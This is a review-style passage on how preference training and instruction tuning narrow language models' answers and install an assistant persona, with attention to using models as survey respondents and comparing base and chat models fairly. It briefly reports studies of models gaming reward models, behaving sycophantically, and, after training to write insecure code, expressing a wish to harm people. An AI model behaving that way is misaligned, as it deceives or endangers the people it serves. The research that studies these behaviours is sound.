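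Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)) and doesn't depend on the starting model. The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce nonsense, since a reward model trained on normal text can give gibberish a decent score. A revised version applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It lowered the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

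The reward model estimates how often judges prefer to receive one answer rather than another, which can differ from how often they would give that answer themselves. A judge who distrusts most people may still prefer an assistant's reply that most people can be trusted, or one that declines to take a side. Even if the model matched judges' preferences perfectly, its answers would therefore not be equivalent to those of a sample of survey respondents.

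In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) apply the same optimum to tasks with checkable answers, where every correct solution earns the same reward. Lowering β then makes wrong answers less likely but leaves the probability ratio between a common correct solution and a rare one unchanged from before training. Where rewards do differ, a small β turns slight differences in reward into huge differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings specify a narrow target distribution, so a better training algorithm would only match it more closely.

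Their remedy, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* sets it out, raises the reward of good answers that the starting model finds unlikely. Two answers end up equally probable if

r(a) − r(b) = β [log p_old(b) − log p_old(a)]

In the four-option item, the third option would need an advantage in r/β of log(0.40/0.35), about 0.13, to draw level with the second.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it, while Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty. The formula is consistent with both positions, because the reward term concentrates probability and the penalty pulls the result back towards the starting model, including any lopsided preferences that model had. Each proposed remedy changes the target distribution instead of looking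 for a better way to reach the old one.

### Mode-seeking and the distance from the optimum

When a model cannot exactly reproduce a distribution with several separate peaks, or modes, its best approximation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With p as the target and q as the model, the forward divergence is Σ p log(p/q) and the reverse divergence is Σ q log(q/p). Lambert explains that the forward divergence penalises the model wherever the target has probability and the model lacks it, which encourages mass-covering, also called mode-covering. The reverse divergence counts only places where the model puts probability, which encourages mode-seeking.

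For example, the target probabilities for four options might be 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49. One imperfect model gives every option 0.25, and another gives the first option 0.97 and the rest 0.01 each.

| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Even, 0.25 each | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Concentrated, 0.97 on the first option | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The even model is closer to the target by the forward measure, even though half its answers are options that should almost never appear. The concentrated model is closer by the reverse measure, but it almost never gives an option that should appear half the time.

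Pretraining and instruction tuning minimise a forward divergence from their data, while RLHF, as derived above, minimises a reverse divergence from p*. A model that matches p* exactly has zero divergence in both directions, so the direction matters only when the network cannot represent the target or training stops before reaching it. This difference alone therefore does not explain the narrowness of chat models.

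Evidence on what happens during training is mixed. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) shows that minimising reverse divergence can move probability onto a subset of the target's likely options within a few training steps, even when the model could represent the whole target. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a single bell curve fitted to a mixture of two by minimising reverse divergence can spread across both. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on β and on how the rewards compare with the old probabilities, and that using a forward penalty in the objective doesn't guarantee it either.

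Training can miss the optimum for other reasons too. In RLHF the model learns from answers it generates itself, so an answer with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever receive a reward, however good it is. Developers also stop training early, partly because the model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping at the same distance from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian account does not explain why the average reward in earlier RLHF experiments grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

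Some recipes leave out the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model, Think, had none. In theory, the optimum without a penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but the variety of the model's answers rose slightly during that stage. The formula for p* therefore helps predict which way a reward pushes the probabilities, but it is a poor guide to how far they move.

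### Variety among simulated people

Psychologists who use a model in place of a sample of people need its answers to vary as people's do. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference training reduces this variation. They compared five pairs of models, all with 7 billion parameters, and called the preference-trained model in each pair "aligned".

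| Base family | Not aligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Openchat | Starling |
| Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral |
| Gemma | Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 (base model) | Llama-Chat |
| Llama 2 | Tulu | Tulu-DPO |

The first task came from an experiment in which people chose, from 88 colour chips, the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person answered twice for each word. The models also answered twice, giving each colour as a six-digit code, for 199 words and 150 simulated participants.

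Asking each person twice shows whether answers vary because individuals differ or because everyone shares the same uncertainty. If everyone has the same vague idea of the colour of "obligation", one person's two answers will differ about as much as the answers of two different people. If each person has a definite but different idea, one person's answers will be close together and different people's will be far apart. For each word, Murthy and colleagues therefore took the difference between these two distances, measured by how different the colours look, divided it by √2 and averaged it over participants. A score near zero means that the members of a population are nearly identical, and people averaged 15.82.

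The researchers tried two ways of making the simulated participants differ from one another. They raised the temperature from each model's default to 1.5 and 2.0, and they added text before the question. This text was either a persona with race, gender, age, home town and occupation, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or a Wikipedia sentence with its words scrambled.

No model reached the human score under any condition. In a regression, alignment lowered the score by 0.495, although the Gemma pair did not follow this pattern when the temperature changed. Added text raised variety more than temperature did, with coefficients of 0.294 and 0.093. Unrelated and scrambled sentences raised variety more than personas did, so it is doubtful that the increase had much to do with the people the personas described.

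The second task asked, for example, whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. It covered ten animals and ten American politicians, with 1,800 simulated participants. A clustering model estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below the human level, and only a few unaligned ones reached it. Alignment lowered the probability by 0.079. Unlike people, the models did not show more variety for politicians than for animals.

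Two people chosen at random agreed about half the time, and two simulated participants agreed equally often or less. But the simulated answers rarely fell into groups with consistent views, which makes much of their disagreement look like noise. A researcher who checked only how much the answers varied could have mistaken them for answers from a realistic mix of people.

The study's title refers to alignment in general, but its evidence concerns preference training relative to other fine-tuning. Murthy and colleagues dropped Llama 2, the only true base model, from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers, and they dropped Tulu from the colour task for the same reason. Most of the remaining comparisons are between models that differ by more than one training stage. For example, Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral both descend from Mistral 7B, but different developers trained them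 on different data. Openchat, which the study groups with the unaligned models, had already undergone a form of reinforcement learning.

### Instruction tuning and preference training as separate causes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites Kirk and colleagues (2024) for the finding that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. It also lists studies that disagree about which stage is responsible. One study, on story writing, found the steepest fall at DPO. Another, on creative tasks, attributed the loss to the reward step, and a third, on reasoning, attributed it to supervised tuning.

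The Olmo 3 checkpoints allow a more direct comparison. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, across 15 tasks including summaries, code, stories and contested questions. They measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Olmo 3 branch | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
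|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning directly on the base model | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In both full branches, supervised training on examples, rather than preference training, accounts for most of the lost diversity. The researchers link the large drop in Think to its data, about 2.3 million written-out solutions from only two other models. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Its 38% is a net figure because Instruct started from Think's narrowed checkpoint and regained some of the lost diversity.

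The effect of DPO also depends on the training that precedes it. DPO removed 23 points of diversity in Instruct, which had more diversity before DPO, and only 4 in Think. A single percentage for "the effect of preference training" would therefore describe only one training recipe. These results also do not rule out that preference training changes survey answers, because a stage that moves probability from one narrow set of answers to another could reverse the model's answers without changing the diversity score.

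More varied wording can hide a narrower range of meanings. In story writing, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over tasks, the number of effectively different answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Think's loss of diversity was especially large, at 78%, on PRISM, a set of prompts on contested values that is the closest of the 15 tasks to an opinion survey.

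Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because many of a base model's different answers to a mathematics problem are wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with only correct answers, on tasks where a program could check them. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained among the correct answers, compared with only 38% on one set of programming problems. Opinion items can't be filtered this way because they have no correct answer. If people are divided, a rare answer belongs in the distribution, so narrowing should hurt a model's performance most on the items where people disagree most. A later section examines this trade-off with the benchmark SimBench.

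Making the Think models skip their written reasoning lowered accuracy but left the diversity of their final answers almost unchanged. Further training can have a larger effect. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 released models to draw random numbers from stated mathematical distributions. On distributions absent from that training, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers when asked for things like a random city, and the bulk of the probability covered 10 to 100 times as many first tokens. Some models became less accurate at arithmetic. A narrow chat model can thus relearn to spread its answers, but the broader distribution is not necessarily the base model's, which this training did not target.

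## The assistant persona as respondent

Post-training changes the probabilities of competing answers and also determines which persona gives them. A base model can continue a text in the voice of a novelist, a forum user or a survey participant, while a chat model nearly always replies as an assistant. The "I" at the start of a test item therefore refers to someone different after post-training, even though the item's wording is the same.

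### How one speaker replaces many

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Knowing the speaker makes the rest of a text easier to predict, so many researchers suppose that base models learn to imitate the personas in their training data.

Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by prompting alone. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a program that places a hidden preamble before the user's words. The preamble introduces a dialogue and describes the agent in it, and a few sample exchanges follow. The base model continues the script, and the most plausible next line is one that fits the character. One early version used fourteen sample conversations, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay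 from the AI developer Anthropic.

Post-training makes the assistant character the default. Nearly all the example answers in instruction tuning come from the same sort of helpful speaker, and the judges in preference training choose between two replies that this speaker might give. Some developers also write down the character they want, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. In training, the assistant's words always follow the chat template's marker for its turn, so the model learns to write as the assistant after that marker. Without the template, the model can stop writing as the assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued them as part of a data file from a programming notebook.

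Changing the speaker alone can greatly alter a survey result. Suppose the item is "I worry about things" and the model's text could come from three kinds of speaker. The figures are invented.

| Speaker | Agrees with the item | Weight before post-training | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious diarist | 90% | 30% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary survey participant | 40% | 60% | 1.3% |
| AI assistant | 5% | 10% | 98% |

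The weighted average of the speakers' agreement, calculated as it was earlier for groups of writers, falls from about 52% to 6%, although no speaker has changed their mind.

### What a chat model's "I" refers to

Unlike most survey participants, an assistant can respond to "I worry about things" by refusing to answer, or by choosing an option and adding that an AI has no worries. Models sometimes refuse even without post-training. The forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models 90%. But a refusal of a harmless personality item mostly reflects how the developer wants the assistant to talk about itself.

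Developers also train self-descriptions directly. In 2023, ChatGPT told Shanahan and colleagues that its use of "I" was "a linguistic convention" and no sign of consciousness. Marks and colleagues list four policies a developer could adopt on emotions: train the assistant to deny having any, train it to express whichever emotions users like, interfere as little as possible, or give it a standard statement that the matter is uncertain. Each policy would produce a different score on an anxiety scale. Marks and colleagues think even minimal interference would not make the answers authentic, because the assistant would probably copy emotional expressions common in its pretraining text.

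The persona also speaks as an AI less consistently than its disclaimers suggest. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A chat model can thus answer one item as an AI and the next as a person, and a total score would combine the two.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the speaker a model replies as affects its answers, independently of the speaker's opinions. As a control, the researchers trained models to reply as a person without teaching them any of the beliefs under study. After this training, the share of replies to 40 messages from users in distress that suggested seeking help fell by 33 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 23 for Qwen3-8B. It also fell by 10 points for a Gemma model, but that could have been due to chance.

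### Role play and persona selection

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model in dialogue is best understood as playing a role. They describe the model as maintaining a "superposition of simulacra", a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than one character fixed in advance. Each new sentence rules out some of these characters.

In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout, whereas a language model only has to produce answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. A questionnaire given in one conversation has the same weakness. A model that happens to agree with the first anxiety item may agree with later ones because they fit the character implied by its first answer, so consistent answers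 do not show that it had the trait before the questionnaire began.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model. On that view, a study that runs a hundred fresh conversations has a hundred very similar participants rather than one participant questioned a hundred times.

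Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models and say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their metaphor. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to chat models. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. The model in effect learns what kind of person would give this reply to this prompt, and the assistant becomes more like that person in other contexts.

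Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests went on to express a wish to harm people. Models that learned nearly the same outputs from prompts explicitly requesting insecure code did not become hostile. The persona account would explain this difference, because it treats secretly sabotaging code as evidence of malice and supplying bad code on request as evidence only of obedience. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides a less direct test of the account. It reports that assistants trained only on third-person stories about human characters absorb traits from the characters they resemble.

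If the account is right, an assistant can have a stable answer to a test item that no developer considered. For example, training it to be patient and polite would be enough for it to score high on agreeableness, even without training on a personality test.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant persona in chat models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing text. They had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. They then averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the model's default behaviour, and it closely matches the main way the roles differ. Evaluators and consultants lie towards one end, with the default assistant almost at the extreme,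 and bards and ghosts lie towards the other.

The researchers then steered the models by adding or subtracting this direction during generation. When they told Qwen 3 32B to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. An instruction to play a role therefore does not always change who the model's "I" refers to.

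To find out whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" and generated 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants, fewer with a spiritual purpose, and more who described themselves with traits such as friendly and kind. The speakers were mostly human. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona comes mainly from helpful human characters and acquires its identity as an AI during post-training.

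The experiment supports persona selection by showing that the direction already has a related meaning in base models, but it does not show that post-training works mainly by moving a model along that direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for traits such as sycophancy appear early in pretraining and still steer the finished chat models, although each stage of post-training changes how they are expressed.

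Lu and colleagues also found that the persona can drift within a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to the assistant persona when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Many psychological questionnaires ask about these subjects. Lu and colleagues did not test questionnaires, but their result suggests that the persona answering a long one could shift partway through.

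### Changes beyond the choice of speaker

In the invented example of the three speakers, selecting a persona changes only how much weight each speaker gets. Marks and colleagues also allow post-training to refine the assistant, which changes how often that one speaker agrees. The rival view is that post-training changes the model's dispositions more broadly, so that they show up whichever speaker it is writing. One way to test this is to have the model write the words of someone other than the assistant.

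In one such test, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped at "it came up". One task was a probability problem, among the tasks the model most prefers, and the other was a harmful task it strongly disfavours. Although the next word was still part of the user's message, the model gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome it would prefer as an assistant. Its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

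This paired comparison is evidence against the idea that a chat model is still a neutral simulator with a new default character. It does not show whether the network itself acquired preferences, the assistant's traits affect how the model portrays other speakers, or the model learned to expect stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence is enough to choose between these explanations, and they are unsure how complete their own account is.

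*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how much personal attributes in the prompt change a model's answers before and after post-training. The average effect in the tuned models was 0.76 to 4.96 times that in their base models. In OLMo-3, instruction tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but differences between genders shrank in all three tasks. Simple sharpening cannot explain this mixed pattern, because it would multiply every difference in log-odds by the same factor. A change of default speaker cannot explain it either if the prompt fixes who is speaking. That is doubtful for chat models, which may answer as an assistant imitating the person described.

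The forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* raises a different objection, to the idea of a role itself. It contrasts the assistant with a simulated John F. Kennedy. A model playing Kennedy would soon meet contradictions, such as its own fluency in dozens of programming languages, whereas a model playing an AI assistant meets users and coding tools, as an AI assistant would expect. The post argues that reinforcement learning and the many texts about language models in pretraining data push the model towards an accurate picture of itself, though developers can still choose traits that no evidence settles. In a debate quoted in the post, Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, replies that whether post-training sets the assistant apart from other characters is an empirical question, and that much of the evidence suggests that it doesn't.

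Even if the post is right, its argument only weakly supports giving questionnaires to chat models. A chat model could learn from experience whether "I make mistakes in arithmetic" is true of it, but it could not learn in a comparable way whether "I enjoy parties" is true. Personality inventories contain many more items like the second.

### Self-reported traits and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The models completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three prompts and three temperatures.

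The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Each rise of one standard deviation in openness multiplied the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by about 4.4 (e^1.48). Han and colleagues interpret the coefficient, 1.48, as a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between the groups, but it measures a change in log odds, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The tuned models' answers also varied less on every trait except agreeableness. Variability fell by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation according to the main text, but by 60 to 66% according to a figure caption. In the tuned models, self-regulation was more strongly related to the other traits, mostly in the directions found in people.

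These results fit the persona account, but small base models are a weak baseline. As the census experiments showed, such models often choose options for reasons unrelated to their content. Random answers on a five-point scale average 3 for every trait, vary a lot and hardly correlate. Replacing them with the answers of one agreeable character would raise the favourable scores, reduce the variation and strengthen the correlations. Han and colleagues describe a personality that emerges and stabilises, but part of the change may be that the tuned models have begun to respond to the content of the questions.

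They then tested whether the self-reports predict behaviour in 12 tuned models, including larger ones such as GPT-4o. One task measured risk-taking by how many cards the model chose to turn over when some carried penalties. Another measured sycophancy by whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. The other tasks covered stereotyping and two forms of honesty. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82%.

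Han and colleagues found that instructing models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. A chat model's answer to "I stand by my opinions" is therefore poor evidence of whether it will stand by them. They did not give the behavioural tasks to base models, so they cannot show that post-training created the gap between self-report and behaviour.

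### Socially desirable answers

People tend to present themselves favourably in surveys, especially when they feel judged. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for the same tendency in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. The larger the batch, the easier it is to recognise the questionnaire as a personality test. As the batches grew from one item to twenty, GPT-4's scores moved towards the favourable end of every trait, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. The table shows the change from one item to ten for all eight models.

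| Model | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.18 |

A larger batch also gives the model more of its own answers to stay consistent with, which could by itself push the scores in one direction. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as a batch of five items, even when the prompt contained only one. This supports Salecha and colleagues' explanation that the models respond to signs of evaluation. Rewording the items had little effect on the bias, but reversing them all, so that agreeing became the unfavourable answer for desirable traits, cut it by about half.

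None of the eight was a base model. The Llama models were chat or instruct versions, and text-davinci-002 was an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. The study therefore cannot show whether the bias comes from post-training or from human questionnaire answers in the pretraining text, and Salecha and colleagues call for research on the role of preference training. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each simulated person answers once honestly and once to make a good impression. This study also includes no base models.

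*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence on where such scores come from. It varied how the pretraining data portrayed AI and measured the models' Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Post-training removed most of the resulting differences. A system prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless lowered all three scores in the post-trained models.

### When to study the persona

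Researchers should study the persona when their question is about the assistant people use, such as whether it claims to have feelings or which way it leans politically. They should then keep the chat template and the usual system prompt, and count refusals and disclaimers as answers. Questions about how the assistant behaves require behavioural tests, because self-reports predicted behaviour poorly in Han and colleagues' study.

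The assistant persona is a problem when a researcher wants to study people, or what a model learned from text, because the "I" in an item such as "I worry about things" then refers to the assistant. The researcher can instead ask what percentage of adults would agree with the item, or describe a particular person in the prompt, though a later section shows that such descriptions often fail to improve predictions for individuals. Using a base model largely avoids the persona, except where assistant text has entered the pretraining data, but a base model's prompt must make clear who "I" is.

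## Making a fair comparison between base and chat models

Comparing a base model with its chat version isolates the effect of post-training only if the researcher asks both models the same thing in the same way. This is hard because chat models use a chat template and base models do not, and the two also differ in how readily they answer with only an option letter. A difference in the prompt or in how the researcher extracts the answer can therefore look like an effect of post-training, or hide one.

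### Plain text or a chat template

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight base models of up to 9 billion parameters with their chat versions. Each model replied ten times to each of ten prompts that invited it to talk about itself. A separate model judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or a claim of experience, such as "I feel".

| Reply contains | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, chat template |
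|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Post-training appears to reduce claims of experience from 5.5% to 1% when each model is used in its usual format, but to raise them from 5.5% to 15% when both are given plain text. Disclaimers change in the same direction in both comparisons, but 17 of the 41 percentage points between the base and chat models appear only when the chat template is added. Maczan did not run the base models with a template, which might have changed their replies too.

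Base models do not always respond coherently to a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) got better results with multiple-choice questions. They began the assistant's turn with the word "Answer:", and more than 99% of the time the Qwen2.5 base model then wrote the letter that its probabilities favoured. The two papers used different models and different tasks, and writing one letter after a strong cue is much easier than writing a whole reply.

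### A two-by-two design

Running both models in both formats separates the effect of training from the effect of format. Suppose the trust item from the first section gives these invented percentages for "agree".

| | Plain text | Chat template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 56% | +6 |
| Chat model | 62% | 80% | +18 |
| Effect of training | +12 | +24 | |

A study that reads each model in its usual format would report a difference of 80 − 50 = 30 points. There are two ways to divide it:

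- training first, then the template: (62 − 50) + (80 − 62) = 12 + 18
- the template first, then training: (56 − 50) + (80 − 56) = 6 + 24

Both are correct. Averaging them gives 18 points for training and 12 for format, but the averages leave out the interaction between the two. Training has twice the effect when the template is present, so a researcher should report all four percentages here rather than a single number for training.

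Yao and colleagues ran such a design on 13 models, using factual questions with up to four options. They measured how firmly a model holds its answer by the lead of its top option over the second:

lead = log p(top option) − log p(second option)

A lead of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Post-training increased the median lead by a factor of about 2 to 20. For the chat versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and for Tülu 3, the lead was similar with and without the template, so Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the weights. The template raised the chat model's lead from 7–10 to 11–12 for Qwen2.5 and from 5–8 to 14–16 for Mistral. Comparing base and chat models in their usual formats would have overstated the effect of training on those two.

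Leads also affect what a researcher should measure. Yao and colleagues inserted sentences that suggested a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded both how far the log-odds moved and whether the answer changed. If a base model has a lead of 1, a chat model has a lead of 6 and the sentence reduces each lead by 2, only the base model changes its answer. In the experiment, the post-trained models changed their answers less often than their bases even though the suggestion moved their log-odds at least as much, so counting only changed answers would make them look harder to influence.

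### One format for both, or the best format for each

Testing the base and chat models in the same format shows how post-training's changes to the weights affect responses in that format. Researchers need this comparison to tell whether post-training changed a bias. If they are instead choosing a model to forecast a survey, they want to know which performs better when used well, so they need to test each one in the format that suits it.

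Researchers disagree about which prompt format to use by default. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses each model's native format for its main comparison and tests each model in the other's format as a control. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tests chat models with and without the chat template but compares base models only with the results from chat models without it. *LLM DNA* (2025) argues that omitting templates is fairer, because doing so made its method 1 to 3% more accurate at detecting which models are related. This is a weak reason to omit them in psychological tasks, where removing the template may also remove the assistant persona the researcher wants to study.

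A model may also perform better outside its native format. Binz and colleagues found that chat models predicted human responses worse with their chat templates than without them. A researcher who wants each model's best format has to search for it, and should try the same number of formats on both models, since the model that gets more attempts has an advantage. The researcher should also choose the formats using items that are not in the final test.

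Using the chat template sometimes changes only the size of a result. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) gave Qwen2.5 base and chat models the same plain prompts, then repeated the test with the template. At every model size, the chat model matched a reference ranking better than the base model did in both formats, but the margins for two of the chat models were much larger with the template.

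### Worked examples in the prompt

With a few solved examples in the prompt, a base model can continue the text as a questionnaire with short answers. For a chat model, an instruction is usually enough. But examples also influence which answer a model gives, so if only the base model gets them, the prompts differ in content as well as format.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that an example answer in the prompt can strongly influence a chat model's choices. The study tested six chat models on 414 questions about public issues from Santurkar and colleagues' collection, each in ten option orders. One prompt included a dummy question with the options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3" and the line "Answer: C". With this prompt, the most probable letter from the largest model, Llama 2 70B Chat, was C about 85% of the time. When the prompt had no example, only an instruction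 to start with a single letter, it was C 32% of the time. Changing the example's answer to "A/B/C" moved the choices towards A and B.

On a factual test, the examples can have correct answers spread evenly over the answer letters. Wang and colleagues consider examples unsuitable for opinion questions, which have no correct answer to show. If a base model still needs examples, researchers can give both models the same set and rotate the answer letters, which at least keeps the influence of any one letter from building up.

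Examples can also supply facts about people. Meister and colleagues asked models to predict the answers of groups such as Democrats or women, and in one condition gave them the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. This improved the predictions of every model except GPT-3.5. If a base model is given such examples and a chat model is not, the base model's prompt would contain information about the group that the chat model's prompt lacks.

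### First tokens and written answers

The main experiment in *My Answer is C* checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the answer the model went on to write. A classifier, 99% accurate on held-out replies, labelled each written reply as one of the options or a refusal. The two answers differed on 66.2% of the opinion items for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. Mistral models generally had fewer mismatches than Llama models. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, since the 7B model refused 51.4% of the questions, but a considerable share remained after excluding them.

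In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out that the first token of a reply may be a valid letter without being the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". As a remedy, they tested starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, this raised the chat model Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 72.1% correct, but Qwen-2-7B only from 68.9% to 69.1%. Without the added words, a researcher comparing Gemma's base and chat versions might conclude that post-training had destroyed much of the model's knowledge.

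The remedy lowered Gemma-7B's score on a test of moral decisions from 77.5% to 64.3%. On sensitive questions, it may also suppress refusals, which are part of the persona's behaviour.

Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the first-token letter matched the written letter in roughly 98% of cases or more for all but two of their models. Their instruction to answer with one letter cannot fully explain this, because Wang and colleagues gave a similar instruction on MMLU and Llama 2 7B Chat still mismatched 51.4% of the time. However, Wang and colleagues put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, whereas Yao and colleagues put it in the assistant's turn, so the model only had to complete it. Yao and colleagues also used newer models and factual questions. Together, the results show that first-token probabilities can work for chat models in a well-controlled set-up, but that researchers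 need to check them against the written answers.

Written answers are not always a better measure than first tokens. The 7B Llama model scored 41.0% on MMLU by written answer and 34.9% by first token, but it refused every question on moral scenarios, so it failed that subject completely by written answer. On opinion questions, its written answers also varied much less across option orders than its first tokens did, with an entropy of 0.41 against 1.19 under the loosest instruction. Some of that stability probably comes from refusals, which stay the same in any order. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), confirms that written answers are more robust to prompt changes, except in a Mistral model whose written answers and first tokens agreed and were about equally robust.

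### Probability on the options and missing answers

Rescaling hides how often a model would give any of the options, so researchers should report, for both models, either the total probability on the options before rescaling or the share of replies with no usable answer. Base models also sometimes give no option. In Yao and colleagues' study, the Mistral base model wrote no answer letter on 5% of MMLU prompts in plain text and 10% in the chat template. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with letters after a second user message, so Yao and colleagues dropped it from that part of the study.

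How a researcher treats missing answers can by itself create a difference between the models. Suppose a chat model refuses half the time and agrees in 80% of its other replies. Its agreement rate is 80% if the researcher leaves out refusals and 40% if the researcher counts them. A researcher would mix these two definitions by scoring the base model on option probabilities, which exclude refusals, and the chat model on written text, which includes them. Leaving out refused questions for the chat model alone would also make the comparison unfair, because the base model's average would then include harder or more sensitive questions that the chat model's average omits.

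### Option probabilities and stated distributions

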